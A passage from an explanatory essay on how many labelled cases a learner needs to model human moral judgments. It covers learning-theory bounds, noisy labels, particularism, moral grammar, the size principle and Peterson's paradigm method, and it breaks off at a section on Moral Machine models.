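Jiang and Harvey report that in a 2012 survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, 81% of American participants and 52% of Chinese participants said they would flip the switch, while 39% and 22% said they would push the man off the footbridge. These figures can be used to check how much correcting the level would help. Suppose a model trained on the American answers is then given Chinese answers to the switch case alone.

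1. In log-odds, American approval of the switch is 1.45 and Chinese approval is 0.08. The model can match the Chinese figure by raising *b* by 1.37.
2. American approval of the push is −0.45 in log-odds. The same correction lowers it to −1.82, which is 14%.
3. The actual Chinese figure was 22%. Without any correction, the model would have predicted 39%.

One local case cuts the error in the footbridge prediction from 17 percentage points to 8. The correction overshoots because the Chinese participants distinguished less between the two cases, so their weight on pushing differs as well as their overall level of approval. Chinese answers to the footbridge case would correct the weight too. Neither correction takes much data, since 100 people's answers are enough to estimate an approval rate to within about 10 percentage points.

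Adjusting the level does not help when a feature matters in one society but not in another. If a model trained on Americans, who excuse accidents, received a thousand labels from Yasawa, all about deliberate wrongs, it would learn how harshly people there judge deliberate wrongs but would still predict that they excuse accidents. Revealing the error would take local labels for accidents, and whoever collects the labels has to think to ask about them.

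A feature missing from the descriptions is even harder to correct, because it can look like a difference in level. If the Yali refuse to sacrifice one man mainly because his family would take revenge, a model given only the numbers of lives and the method of killing could still fit their answers by raising *b*. Its predictions would be right as long as every victim had relatives nearby. But the Yali might well approve of sacrificing a stranger with no family, and the model would still predict a refusal. More labels from the Yali would not help unless the descriptions mentioned the victim's family.

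## How many labelled cases each shape requires

If the descriptions include every feature that matters, the number of labelled cases a learner needs depends mainly on how many possible judgment functions it must choose among. Some shapes allow far more functions than others.

### A guarantee for any finite list of rules

A standard result in learning theory covers every model class with a finite number of candidates, *N*. Suppose one candidate is the true rule, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all *m* labelled cases. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its choice will be wrong on at most a share *ε* of new cases, as long as:

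*m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))*

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give a short proof:

1. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a share *ε* of cases. The chance that it gets one random labelled case right is less than 1 − *ε*, so the chance that it gets all *m* right is less than (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is at most *e*^(−*εm*).
2. There are fewer than *N* bad candidates, so the chance that any of them gets all *m* cases right is less than *N·e*^(−*εm*).
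3. Requiring this to be at most *δ* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

The bound gives a sufficient number of cases, but fewer may be enough. This is because Step 2 adds up the chances for all the bad candidates, even though similar rules tend to pass or fail the same cases.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents the result as a partial answer to David Hume's puzzle about how past observations can justify predictions. The formula contains only the logarithm of *N*, so squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the number of cases required. But the learner has to start with a limited class of candidates, and no finite number of cases can guarantee zero error or rule out a misleading sample.

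### From checklists to arbitrary rules

The table applies the bound to rules about *d* yes/no features, with 5% error and a 5% chance of failure. The last row comes from a separate calculation.

| Type of rule | Number of rules | Cases, 10 features | Cases, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | at most 2^(*d*+1)·*d*! | 515 | 1,200 |
| Weighted sum with a cutoff | at most 2^(*d*²) | 1,450 | 5,600 |
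| The same, with interactions between pairs | fewer than 2^(*d*³/2) | 7,000 | 55,500 |
| Any rule at all | 2^(2^*d*) | 2,360 | 2.4 million |

A checklist is a simple lexical rule in which the learner goes through the features in a fixed order and the first one present decides the verdict. If none is present, a default verdict applies. For example, the answer might be no if the death is a means, otherwise yes if the victim would have died anyway, and so on. With *d* features, there are *d*! possible orders, two verdicts for each feature and two defaults.

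The weighted sum is the additive model with a yes or no answer. *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2018) gives the counts for weighted sums with and without interactions. A tighter count lowers the figures for sums without interactions to about 1,160 and 4,770. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) proves that this tighter count is almost exact when there are many features.

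If any rule is possible, a label gives no information about other cases, so the learner has to guess every case it has no label for. Half of its guesses will be right, so an error of 5% requires labels for 90% of cases. If *d* binary features give *M* = 2^*d* equally likely cases, a share *e*^(−*m/M*) of them is still unlabelled after *m* random draws. Setting this share to 10% gives *m* = *M* ln 10, which is 2,360 for 10 features. That is an average rather than a guarantee, but it shows how loose the bound can be. The bound requires 7,000 cases to learn a weighted sum with interactions between pairs of 10 features, about three times as many as it takes to learn any rule at all.

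With 20 features, allowing every pair to interact raises the number of labelled cases needed for the guarantee about tenfold, but this is still only about 2% of what an arbitrary rule requires. Context dependence is therefore feasible to learn if it is limited to pairs of features.

A learner can consider several shapes without choosing one in advance, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to divide the permitted chance of failure between them. If the learner splits its 5% chance equally between the first three classes in the table, each requirement rises by (ln 3)/0.05, or about 22 cases. The learner can stop as soon as a rule from one class fits as many cases as that class requires. Being unsure whether people follow a checklist or weigh features against each other therefore adds very few labelled cases to the requirement.

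### Learning an order of priorities

Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, studied rules that compare two options, as in the choice between two kidney patients. Each rule puts the features in order, and the first feature on which the options differ settles the choice. The learner has to work out this order and whether having each feature counts for or against an option.

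They measured the difficulty of this task by the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of cases for which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The number of labels required grows in proportion to it. For lexicographic rules, the VC dimension is exactly the number of features. It is at least that large because a rule can count each feature for or against an option independently of the others. With 20 features, there are 20 comparisons in which the two options differ in a single feature, and the answer to the last cannot be inferred from the other 19.

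Weighted sums have the same VC dimension as checklists over the same features, or one more if the learner also has to find the cutoff. So checklists have a smaller advantage than the table's figures of 1,200 and 5,600 suggest, and part of the gap comes from the looseness of the bound. A learner that assumes a weighted sum also loses little if the true rule is lexical, since weights that double with each step up in priority reproduce any strict ranking of yes/no features. Assuming a lexical rule when the truth is a weighted sum is worse, because no order of priorities can reproduce the judgments of a person who lets two minor considerations outweigh a major one.

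Enough labels help only if the learner can find a rule that fits them. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) gives an efficient method for finding a checklist that fits all the labels, if one exists. Schmitt and Martignon did the same for comparisons. Their method picks the feature with the fewest errors, sets aside every comparison that this feature settles, and repeats with the rest.

It is essential to set aside the comparisons that a higher-ranked feature has already decided. In one of their examples, a person decides four comparisons by checking three features in the order A, B, C. B points to the right option in only half of the comparisons where the options differ on it, while C does so in two thirds. Ranking the features by overall reliability would put C above B and get one comparison wrong. B seems unreliable only because A overrules it in the other half. A feature's average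 effect across many dilemmas can therefore be a poor guide to its place in someone's priorities.

The task becomes much harder if no order fits every answer, as will usually happen with real people. Schmitt and Martignon proved that finding the order with the fewest mistakes is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. In such cases, their own method sometimes makes at least ten times as many mistakes as the best order when there are 20 features.

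This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. *Randomized Algorithms*, a paper on inferring such orders from consumers' choices, mentions an exact method for small problems. The number of mistakes a feature adds depends on which features come before it but not on their order, so the method can search sets of features instead of orders. Twenty features have 2.4 billion billion orders but only about a million subsets, which a computer can easily check.

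### Random cases and chosen questions

All the figures so far are for labelled cases drawn at random. Someone who can choose which cases to have labelled may need far fewer, and the clearest example is learning a single numerical threshold.

Suppose a person accepts using a death as a means if it saves at least 100 lives, and the learner knows only that the threshold is between 1 and about a million. That range contains 20 doublings, so placing the threshold one doubling too high or too low gives an error of 5%. With *m* random labelled cases spread evenly over the doublings, the learner's error can exceed 5% only if no case falls within one doubling below the threshold, or none within one doubling above it. The chance of this is at most 2*e*^(−0.05*m*), which drops below 5% at 74 cases.

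If the learner instead asks about the middle of the remaining range each time, five questions are enough:

| Lives saved | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | yes | 1 to 1,024 |
| 32 | no | 32 to 1,024 |
| 181 | yes | 32 to 181 |
| 76 | no | 76 to 181 |
| 117 | yes | 76 to 117 |

The number of thresholds a learner must find depends on the shape of the judgment function. Suppose that 10 yes/no features affect the threshold. If each feature moves it by a fixed number of doublings, the learner can measure the threshold once with no features present and once with each feature alone. This takes 55 questions, five for each of the 11 thresholds, although small measurement errors add up when several features are present. If the features can interact in any way, each of the 1,024 combinations has its own threshold, and finding them all takes 5,120 questions.

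Even when a learner chooses its questions and people answer them perfectly, each yes or no can at best halve the number of candidate rules. According to a lower bound that Xie quotes, there are at least 2^198 different weighted-sum rules for 20 features, so a learner may need 198 questions or more to identify one exactly. A teacher who already knew the rule could convey it with far fewer examples. Xie proved that the smallest set of labelled cases that singles out a weighted-sum rule has, on average, about twice as many cases as there are features, or about 40 for 20 features. Someone who can describe the cases that mark their own boundary may therefore give a learner much more information than someone who only answers its questions.

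A single wrong answer can make the halving method fail. If the person had mistakenly said no to 1,024, the learner would have searched only above that number and never found the threshold. The learner also has to ask about cases closer and closer to the boundary, where people's answers are least stable, as the repeated kidney questions showed.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people choosing between pairs of options to test how much such problems matter (*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*). They compared random questions with two methods that used earlier answers to choose the next question. One method chose the pair closest to the model's current decision boundary, and the other chose the pair whose answer was expected to be most informative.

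Both methods beat random questions while a simulated person's weights stayed the same. When the weights changed completely partway through, the second method overtook random questions again within about 20 comparisons with five features. With ten features, neither method beat random questions after the change, and sometimes they did worse, because their earlier questions were tailored to the old weights.

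The second method kept its advantage when a person had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged close calls. The advantage mostly disappeared when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, and it shrank when the simulated people used many interactions that the linear model could not represent. Chosen questions therefore work best when the learner already has roughly the right model class and the person's priorities are stable.

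### Why smoothness is not enough

If a learner knows only that a judgment function is smooth, meaning that similar cases get similar evaluations, each label is informative only about nearby cases. The number of separate neighborhoods grows very quickly with the number of features, which statisticians call the *curse of dimensionality*. Dividing each feature's range into tenths gives 100 cells for two features and ten billion for ten. The learner needs labels from most of these cells.

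The smooth trade-off described earlier is easy to learn because it is additive. Even if the learner doesn't know how each of ten features affects the score, it has to estimate only ten separate curves, or 100 values at a resolution of tenths. Allowing every pair of features to interact in any way requires a 10-by-10 grid for each of the 45 pairs, or 4,500 values, which is still far fewer than the ten billion required if all ten features can interact in any way.

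A learner also needs fewer labelled cases if only a few features matter, even if it doesn't know which ones. Suppose the verdict depends in any way on three of 20 yes/no features. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three and 256 possible rules for each choice, so the finite-class bound requires 312 cases. With 1,000 features to choose from, it requires only 550. Long descriptions of a situation therefore require few extra labels if most of the details turn out to be irrelevant, and leaving out a feature that matters is a worse mistake than including some that don't.

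*Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (2021) proves a similar result for functions in which at most a fixed number of yes/no features interact at a time. If features interact only in pairs, going from 20 features to 40 more than quadruples the number of cases required by an older guarantee, but raises the number required by the new one by only about 12%. The new guarantee contains a large unspecified constant, so it shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give a usable number of cases. The limit on interactions must also hold for the answers themselves, such as the share of people who say yes, and not just for a score that determines those answers.

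A function can depend on many features and still have a simple structure. In the fishing example, two features combined into one quantity, the harm that would follow if everyone felt free to act, and that quantity could then combine with others. A function of ten features might consist of nine such two-input steps, which would take nine grids of 100 cells each.

Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* that the number of labelled cases needed to learn a function like this grows exponentially with the number of inputs to each step, but not with the total number of features. Their proof applies to a type of neural network that can have far more adjustable numbers than there are labelled cases.

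Their result concerns the best-fitting network, which a training method may fail to find. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, notes that a compact structure makes a function easy to represent but doesn't guarantee that it can be learned efficiently from inputs and outputs alone. The learner sees only the final verdict and has to guess the steps in between. Information about those steps can help, so it may be worth asking people both whether an act is acceptable and how much harm would follow if everyone felt free to do it. How efficiently such structure can be learned is still an open question, and *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) introduces artificial problems for studying it, in which the steps are known to the researchers but hidden from the learner.

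### The cost of wrong labels

The finite-class bound assumes every label is correct. A single wrong label can rule out the true rule, so Angluin and Laird have the learner pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. They assume each label is wrong with the same probability *η*, independently of the case.

If each label has the same chance *η* of being wrong, the true rule disagrees with a share *η* of the labels on average. A rule that is wrong on a share *ε* of cases disagrees with an average share of *η* + *ε*(1 − 2*η*), because wrong labels sometimes match its mistakes. With 8% wrong labels and an error of 5%, the learner has to distinguish disagreement rates of 8% and 12.2%. With 40% wrong labels and the same error, the rates are 40% and 41%.

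One can estimate the cost by considering only the cases on which the two rules differ. The bad rule does at least as well as the true one only if half or more of the labels on those cases are wrong. A standard limit on the chance of this shows that the finite-class guarantee still holds if the number of cases is multiplied by:

*1 / (1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))*

| Share of wrong labels | 0% | 8% | 25% | 40% | 47% |
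|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases multiplied by | 1 | 2.2 | 7.5 | about 50 | about 555 |

If everyone is equally unreliable, responses to the repeated sacrificial dilemmas imply an error rate of 8%. That rate would raise the requirement for a checklist with 10 features from 515 labelled cases to about 1,125, so ordinary inconsistency adds a modest number of cases.

Disagreement between people can increase the number of labels needed much more. If a learner must predict the majority's choice and gets one label per case from a random person, 47% of its labels will be wrong for pairs like the kidney patients who divided people most evenly. If every case were this close, the learner would need hundreds of times as many labels as it would if everyone agreed. But few cases in most collections of dilemmas are this close, and predicting the wrong majority matters least where people are almost evenly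 divided.

Errors that follow a pattern are harder to overcome than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a proof that, for most model classes, no method is certain to succeed if an adversary can corrupt a share of the cases at least as large as the learner's target error. Even without an adversary, the wording of a question can push many answers in the same direction, and collecting more answers to the same question will not reveal this.

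The model class may also contain no correct rule, as when a linear model has to represent a person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents. The learner can then still estimate how well its chosen rule will do on new cases. In the version of the bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, with all *N* candidates treated equally, the error on new cases exceeds the error on the labelled ones by at most:

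*√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)*

Keeping this gap below five percentage points for the 10-feature checklists takes about 5,150 cases, ten times as many as before. Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases needed. More labels make the estimate more accurate but don't reduce the errors of the best rule in the class.

### New cases from a different source

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Angluin and Laird illustrate this with a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller at one border crossing. The officer's rule should work for the usual mix of travellers there, but might not work elsewhere in the country.

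The labelled cases may include few of the moral situations that matter most. Suppose that 1% of the labelled cases involve more than 1,000 lives. A learner could get all of these wrong and the rest right, and its error would be 1%, well within the 5% target. If 20% of the cases it later judges are of this kind and it gets them wrong too, its error on the new cases will be at least 20%.

If no kind of case is more than *k* times as common among the new cases as among the labelled ones, the error can grow by at most a factor of *k*. If the new cases include a kind absent from the labelled ones, there is no such limit, however many labels the learner has.

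## Whether people learn moral boundaries from few examples

A learner that considers every possible rule about 20 yes/no features needs about 2.4 million labelled cases, or 365 a day from birth to the age of 18. No child hears that many moral verdicts, yet most adults can judge situations they have never come across. This is possible only if moral verdicts follow a pattern much simpler than an arbitrary rule, and if learners tend to guess the right kind of pattern. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the pattern exists, while psychologists have mostly argued about where the guesses come from.

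### Whether there has to be a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give an example of how facts change a moral judgment. You learn that someone broke a promise and judge that this was wrong. You then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide it was right. Finally, you learn that many more people died as a result, and you return to your first judgment.

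Their target is *particularism*, the view that morality doesn't depend on principles. Its best-known defender is Dancy, who bases it on holism about reasons. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, examines their argument, which has four steps:

1. People learn the word "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it consistently to new cases.
3. This would be incredible if wrong acts had nothing in common apart from being wrong, since the old cases would then be no guide to the new ones.
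4. Acts are right or wrong because of what they are like in other respects. What wrong acts have in common must therefore be a pattern in their descriptive features.

The pattern may be enormously complex, and it need not be a single property that all wrong acts share. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no such property, only overlapping similarities. Suppose that something counts as a game if it has at least two of three features. One game might have the first and second, another the second and third, and another the first and third. No feature is common to all of them, but a simple rule picks them out:

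*x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2*

This is a weighted sum with a cutoff, which is one of the easier kinds of rule to learn, so wrong acts could resemble each other in this loose way and still be easy to recognise.

If moral verdicts depend on descriptive features at all, they must follow a pattern in a trivial sense, because one could list every possible situation with its verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists generally agree that such a list is not a moral principle, because it may be full of irrelevant details and explains nothing. The list also wouldn't help people judge new cases, so the pattern they learn must be much simpler. This argument doesn't establish what that pattern is, and it is weaker where people disagree, as when they split evenly over some of the kidney patients, because there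 is less consistency to explain.

### Learning without principles

*Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (Dancy, 1999) accepts that people learn moral concepts from examples but denies that the examples must be similar in a way that only a believer in principles can accept. Tsu explains that this reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of *prototypes*. People learn what typical members of a category are like, not what all members share, which is why they identify robins as birds more quickly than they do penguins. Someone could similarly learn what typical cruelty is like and judge new cases by how closely they resemble it.

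This is a good answer to anyone who demands a property common to all wrong acts, but a weaker one to Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Resemblance to a typical case also depends on descriptive features, so they could say that this resemblance is the pattern they had in mind.

Dancy also suggested that neural networks might show how to classify cases without principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini explored this idea in 2006 by training a small network on a few short, labeled descriptions of killing and letting die. Guarini concluded that some classification may be possible without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify cases. Someone who doubts a verdict often looks for a second case that differs in one respect and gets a different verdict, then asks whether that difference should matter. To answer, they have to take a view on how the difference affects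 the verdict, and that view is close to a principle.

*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini, 2010) adds that moral analogies can be closer or more distant, and doubts that Dancy's particularism can explain this. Guarini suggests that people who draw analogies are trying to state how cases can be similar, in standards short enough to grasp as a whole. These early networks were tiny and used few cases, so they are little guide to how much of morality a network can learn. But they showed that a system can sort moral cases without anyone writing a principle into it.

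### A pattern too complex to state

John McDowell's objection is more fundamental than Dancy's. Philosophers usually credit him with what Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, calls the *shapelessness thesis*: the things an evaluative term applies to have no real similarity that we can describe without evaluative terms. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while causing pain during a spinal tap is not. On McDowell's view, we may be unable to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the idea of cruelty.

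*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) argues that McDowell meant this to apply to evaluation in general, not just to rich terms like "tactful". In a passage that Väyrynen quotes, Roberts reasons that if a descriptive pattern existed, an outsider could learn to use a community's moral words correctly without engaging with its values. She finds this implausible. Tsu gives the example of a Chinese man who dresses in colorful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch this several times and notice what the performances have in common, but still not know why they count as filial piety.

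Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument doesn't require people to be able to state the moral pattern they learn, so it allows for a pattern too complex for anyone to put into words. Particularists who claim only that nobody could write morality down as a usable set of principles could also accept such a pattern. The philosopher Jay Garfield objects that a pattern must be short and clear for people to learn it, and that nobody has produced one. But children learn the grammar of their language without being able to state it, so a pattern can be learnable and still hard to state.

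The shapelessness thesis rules out even a descriptive pattern that human language can't express, because, as Väyrynen points out, it is a claim about what is possible in principle. Väyrynen also doubts that the difficulty of finding a pattern is special to morality, since it may be just as hard to say what painful things have in common without using the word "painful". As Tsu notes, McDowell claims only that there need not be a descriptive pattern, so he could accept a very complex one. His view does conflict with the claim that there must be a pattern because people can apply moral words to new cases.

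Roberts's outsider suggests testing whether a learner given only descriptive facts and verdicts can predict new verdicts as well as an insider does. Success would be good evidence of a descriptive pattern, unless the descriptions contained words like "murder" or "betray", since insiders would already have done part of the sorting by choosing those words. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the learner might only need more labels or a better model class.

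In McDowell's view, people can apply a word to new cases because they share a "form of life", including a sense of what is outrageous and which things are similar. Someone who already shares these reactions needs few examples to see which acts a word covers, whereas an outsider might need many.

### A grammar of action

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks part of this shared equipment is innate. He takes his model from Noam Chomsky, who argued that children hear too few sentences to work out the grammar of their language from scratch and must be born with some of its structure. This is called the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*.

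In Mikhail's theory, people judge a story by first turning it into a kind of diagram and then applying rules to the diagram. It shows what the agent does, what each act causes, and which effects are goals, means or side effects. One rule forbids *battery*, meaning harmful contact without consent. Another, the principle of double effect, allows a harmful side effect if the act's good effects outweigh it and there is no better option. Together, these rules forbid the push in the footbridge case but permit flipping the switch.

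Few parents teach their children the distinction between means and side effects, and many adults who draw it in their judgments can't explain why. Mikhail infers that they did not learn it from instruction. If he is right, children have far fewer rules to choose from. With only 1,000 candidate rules, for example, the finite-class bound would require about 200 labelled cases.

### The size principle

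In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that children can learn such distinctions from the little evidence they get. They explain this with the *size principle*, which psychologists had already applied to word learning. Under this principle, when several nested hypotheses fit the evidence, the smallest is the most probable.

*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with dice. A friend has dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times. Every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one is (10/6)¹² ≈ 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one. If there is one die of each size from 6 to 10, the probability that she has the six-sided die is 83%.

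The same reasoning applies to the scope of a rule. Suppose a child at nursery hears examples of other children breaking a rule about blocks on the mat. The rule might be a narrow one that forbids putting blocks there, or a wider one that also forbids leaving them there, even if someone else put them down. Every violation of the narrow rule also violates the wide one, but if the wide rule were in force, we would expect some of the examples to involve children who only left blocks on the mat.

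Let *q* be the share of examples under the wide rule that would involve putting blocks down. If the child starts out thinking that the two rules are equally likely and then hears *k* examples, all of this kind, Bayes' theorem gives:

*P(narrow rule) = 1 / (1 + qᵏ)*

| Examples heard | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5 | 67% | 89% | 97% | 99.9% |
| *q* = 0.9 | 53% | 58% | 63% | 74% |

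When *q* is 0.5, five examples are nearly enough to identify the rule. The second row is a reason for caution. Adults may rarely comment on failures to act because these are harder to notice. If so, a child who hears only about actions learns little about the rule.

The inference also depends on someone choosing the examples *because* they are violations. If a parent comments on whatever the child happens to see, approving or disapproving, examples of wrong actions are equally likely under both rules. The child would then have to wait for a verdict on a failure to act to tell the rules apart. Most sample-size guarantees assume that examples are labeled as they come up, in this second way, so a learner who knows that a teacher has picked out violations can sometimes learn from fewer examples.

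Contrary evidence would work much faster. A single example of a child breaking the rule by leaving blocks on the mat would rule out the narrow version.

### One example is enough

Nichols and colleagues tested the idea by showing people sample violations of a rule and asking what else would break it. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants needed only one violation in which someone intentionally caused the outcome to infer that the rule was *act-based*, meaning that it forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it.

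The size principle can't easily explain this on its own. With *q* at 0.5, one example raises the probability of the narrow rule only to 67%, so participants probably expected an act-based rule from the start. That expectation could be innate, as Mikhail might say. Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn it as an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what rules tend to be like. Suppose someone starts with no idea how common act-based rules are and then learns 20 rules, 19 of them act-based. By a standard formula, the probability that the next rule is act-based is (19 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 91%. A single example of that next rule then raises the probability to 95%.

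May reports that recorded conversations with children support the premise, since adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. Nichols also applies the size principle to the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm. Making a classmate cry to create a diversion is one way of knowingly making a classmate cry, so a rule against intended harm is narrower than a rule against all foreseen harm. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) extend the account to rules that apply only to one's own group. Their experiments and models indicate that learners can infer such rules rationally from the evidence, without a deep-rooted tribal bias.

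A list of forbidden acts doesn't settle whether other acts are allowed. Mikhail includes a principle that whatever no rule forbids is permitted, and Nichols, in *Rational rules*, argues that people can learn this principle too. If a teacher sets out to list what is forbidden, anything left out is probably allowed. In a checklist rule, this principle would make "permitted" the default verdict.

The experiments show that adults can infer narrow rules from little evidence, but those adults had already learned many rules, so the results don't establish how children learn their first ones. The cross-cultural evidence is also mixed. A common grammar would explain why people in 42 countries rank the switch, loop and footbridge cases in the same order, but so would a worldwide habit of correcting children more for what they do than for what they allow. Societies differ greatly in how much weight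 they give to intent, which is easier to explain if people learn this from those around them. May suggests that it would count against Nichols's account if AI systems could not learn moral rules from the examples children get.

On both accounts, learners need some concepts and expectations before they see the examples. Someone who couldn't distinguish between doing and allowing would never consider the narrow rule, so they couldn't use the size principle to choose it over a broader one. The accounts differ on whether these concepts and expectations are specific to morality or come from general abilities to understand actions and draw statistical conclusions.

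### Learning how much others count

The size principle helps a learner decide which acts a rule covers, but not how much weight to give the rule when it conflicts with other considerations. A child who hears "don't lie" doesn't learn from it whether to lie to save a life. May notes that parents rarely spell out such exceptions and suspects that people learn them partly from experience, such as finding that nobody gets punished for white lies.

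Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) argue that children can't learn case by case how to trade off particular people's interests, because there are too many combinations and some involve people the child has never met. A circle of 50 people contains 1,225 pairs whose interests could conflict. Children therefore need abstract principles for valuing others, perhaps with different weights, but adults rarely teach them these explicitly.

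*A computational theory of learning moral weights* (Spiteri, Maier and Lieder, 2026) proposes that people learn the weights from the results of their own decisions. If considering someone's welfare turns out better than expected, that person's interests count for more next time, and if it turns out worse, they count for less. In a simplified version, with *w* as the weight on strangers and *η* as the speed of learning, the update is:

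*new w = w + η · (actual outcome − expected outcome)*

For example, if *w* is 0.3 and *η* is 0.05, a person who expects to gain 4 from treating a stranger fairly and instead gains 6 ends up with a weight of 0.4. If the stranger takes advantage of them and they gain only 2, the weight falls to 0.2.

Spiteri, Maier and Lieder simulated such learners in markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, and in environments that reward exploiting them. The simulations reproduced two real patterns linked to markets. One was how much people in different small-scale societies give away in the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money. The other was how often people in 188 Italian municipalities returned lost letters. Learning from outcomes could therefore produce these differences, but the simulations don't show that it did, because places with more developed markets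 also differ in many other ways.

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) gives more direct evidence that people adjust their moral weights. Participants made decisions in which either following rules or weighing costs and benefits led to better consequences, depending on the experimental condition. They came to rely more on whichever approach worked better, without being aware of it. The change carried over from these decisions to a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes.

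This kind of learning uses no labelled cases, because the person finds out how things went rather than what the right verdict was. It can also make old labels outdated, so a model trained on someone's past verdicts may mispredict their later ones after a run of bad experiences, even if it had learned their earlier weights perfectly. A learner who has only a separate weight for each kind of person or group can't use those weights to judge a kind they have never dealt with, so learning from outcomes still needs the abstract principles that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe.

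### Regions around clear cases

The philosopher Martin Peterson has a method that requires very few labels. He developed it for the ethics of technology, drawing on Peter Gärdenfors's idea of concepts as regions in a space, as Peterson (2017) explains. Lokhorst's review *Martin Peterson* (2018) quotes the four steps, which amount to the following:

1. Find some *paradigm cases*, in which there is hardly any doubt about what to do and why.
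2. Identify the principle that best explains the verdict in each one.
3. Compare all cases, old and new, for moral similarity.
4. Treat similarity as distance, and apply to each new case the principle whose paradigm is nearest.

Peterson uses five principles, which concern costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. According to Shea's review *Martin Peterson. The Ethics of Technology* (2019), the paradigm for autonomy is China's "Great Firewall", which censors the internet, and one for costs and benefits is deciding which design improvements to make to a car. Only the principle whose paradigm is nearest to a case applies to it. The judgment function is therefore strict within each region, but which principle applies depends on the situation.

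The regions have straight edges. Suppose that cases differ only in how much freedom is at stake (*x*) and how uncertain the consequences are (*y*), each on a scale from 0 to 10. Put the paradigm for autonomy at (8, 2) and the one for precaution at (2, 6). The edge consists of the points equally far from both:

*(x − 8)² + (y − 2)² = (x − 2)² + (y − 6)²*

When we multiply this out, the squares of *x* and *y* cancel, leaving the straight line *3x − 2y = 7*. With more features, the squares still cancel, and the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line. A nearest-paradigm rule with two paradigms is therefore a weighted sum with a cutoff, in which each feature's weight is proportional to the difference between the paradigms on that feature.

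The method therefore needs only two labelled cases to fix the whole rule, however many features there are. Singling out a weighted sum of 20 features otherwise takes about 40 well-chosen cases on average. The method needs so few because it makes two strong assumptions, that the boundary lies exactly halfway between the paradigms and that the learner already knows how to measure similarity.

Straight edges also limit what the method can represent. If a principle has one paradigm and covers two cases, it must cover every case on the line between them. For example, if it applies at low and high levels of uncertainty, it must also apply at the levels in between. Peterson lets a principle have several paradigms, which allows more complicated regions but requires more labels. Having several paradigms also lets regions overlap, and Peterson says that an act in an overlap can be right to some degree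 and wrong to some degree.

The measure of similarity matters even more than the number of paradigms. A new case at (4, 3) has a squared distance of 17 from the autonomy paradigm and 13 from the precaution paradigm, so precaution applies. If differences in uncertainty count twice as much, the squared distances become 20 and 40, and autonomy applies instead, even though the paradigms and their labels are the same.

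Lokhorst mainly objects that Peterson never says in what respect cases should be similar. He quotes the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who points out that one person might compare cases by how catastrophic their consequences are and another by how fair they are. Tsu makes a similar complaint about Jackson, Pettit and Smith. For example, jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that both count as jade, and whether they are naturally similar depends on how one measures similarity.

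Peterson asked engineering students and professional philosophers to apply the method. Shea reports that only 41% of the philosophers applied the sustainability principle to a climate change case that Peterson considers a paradigm for it. Peterson suggests this may be partly because many of them were American and Americans tend to be sceptical about climate change. Shea finds this unconvincing and thinks that people who disagree about which paradigm is most similar to a case are still weighing competing considerations, which the method was supposed to replace.

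Researchers could estimate a measure of similarity from people's own comparisons, but that takes far more answers than labelling the paradigms. Comparing every pair among 20 cases requires 190 ratings. Two people who agree about every paradigm can also give different similarity ratings, and so judge the cases in between differently.

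## What models fitted to millions of dilemma choices learned

The Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars, collected far more labelled cases than researchers need to fit a weighted sum of about 20 features. There is enough data to also train a neural network, which could represent almost any judgment function, and measure how much better it predicts people's choices than the weighted sum does.

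Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths made this comparison in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020), using 15.2 million decisions about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

### A weighted sum against a neural network

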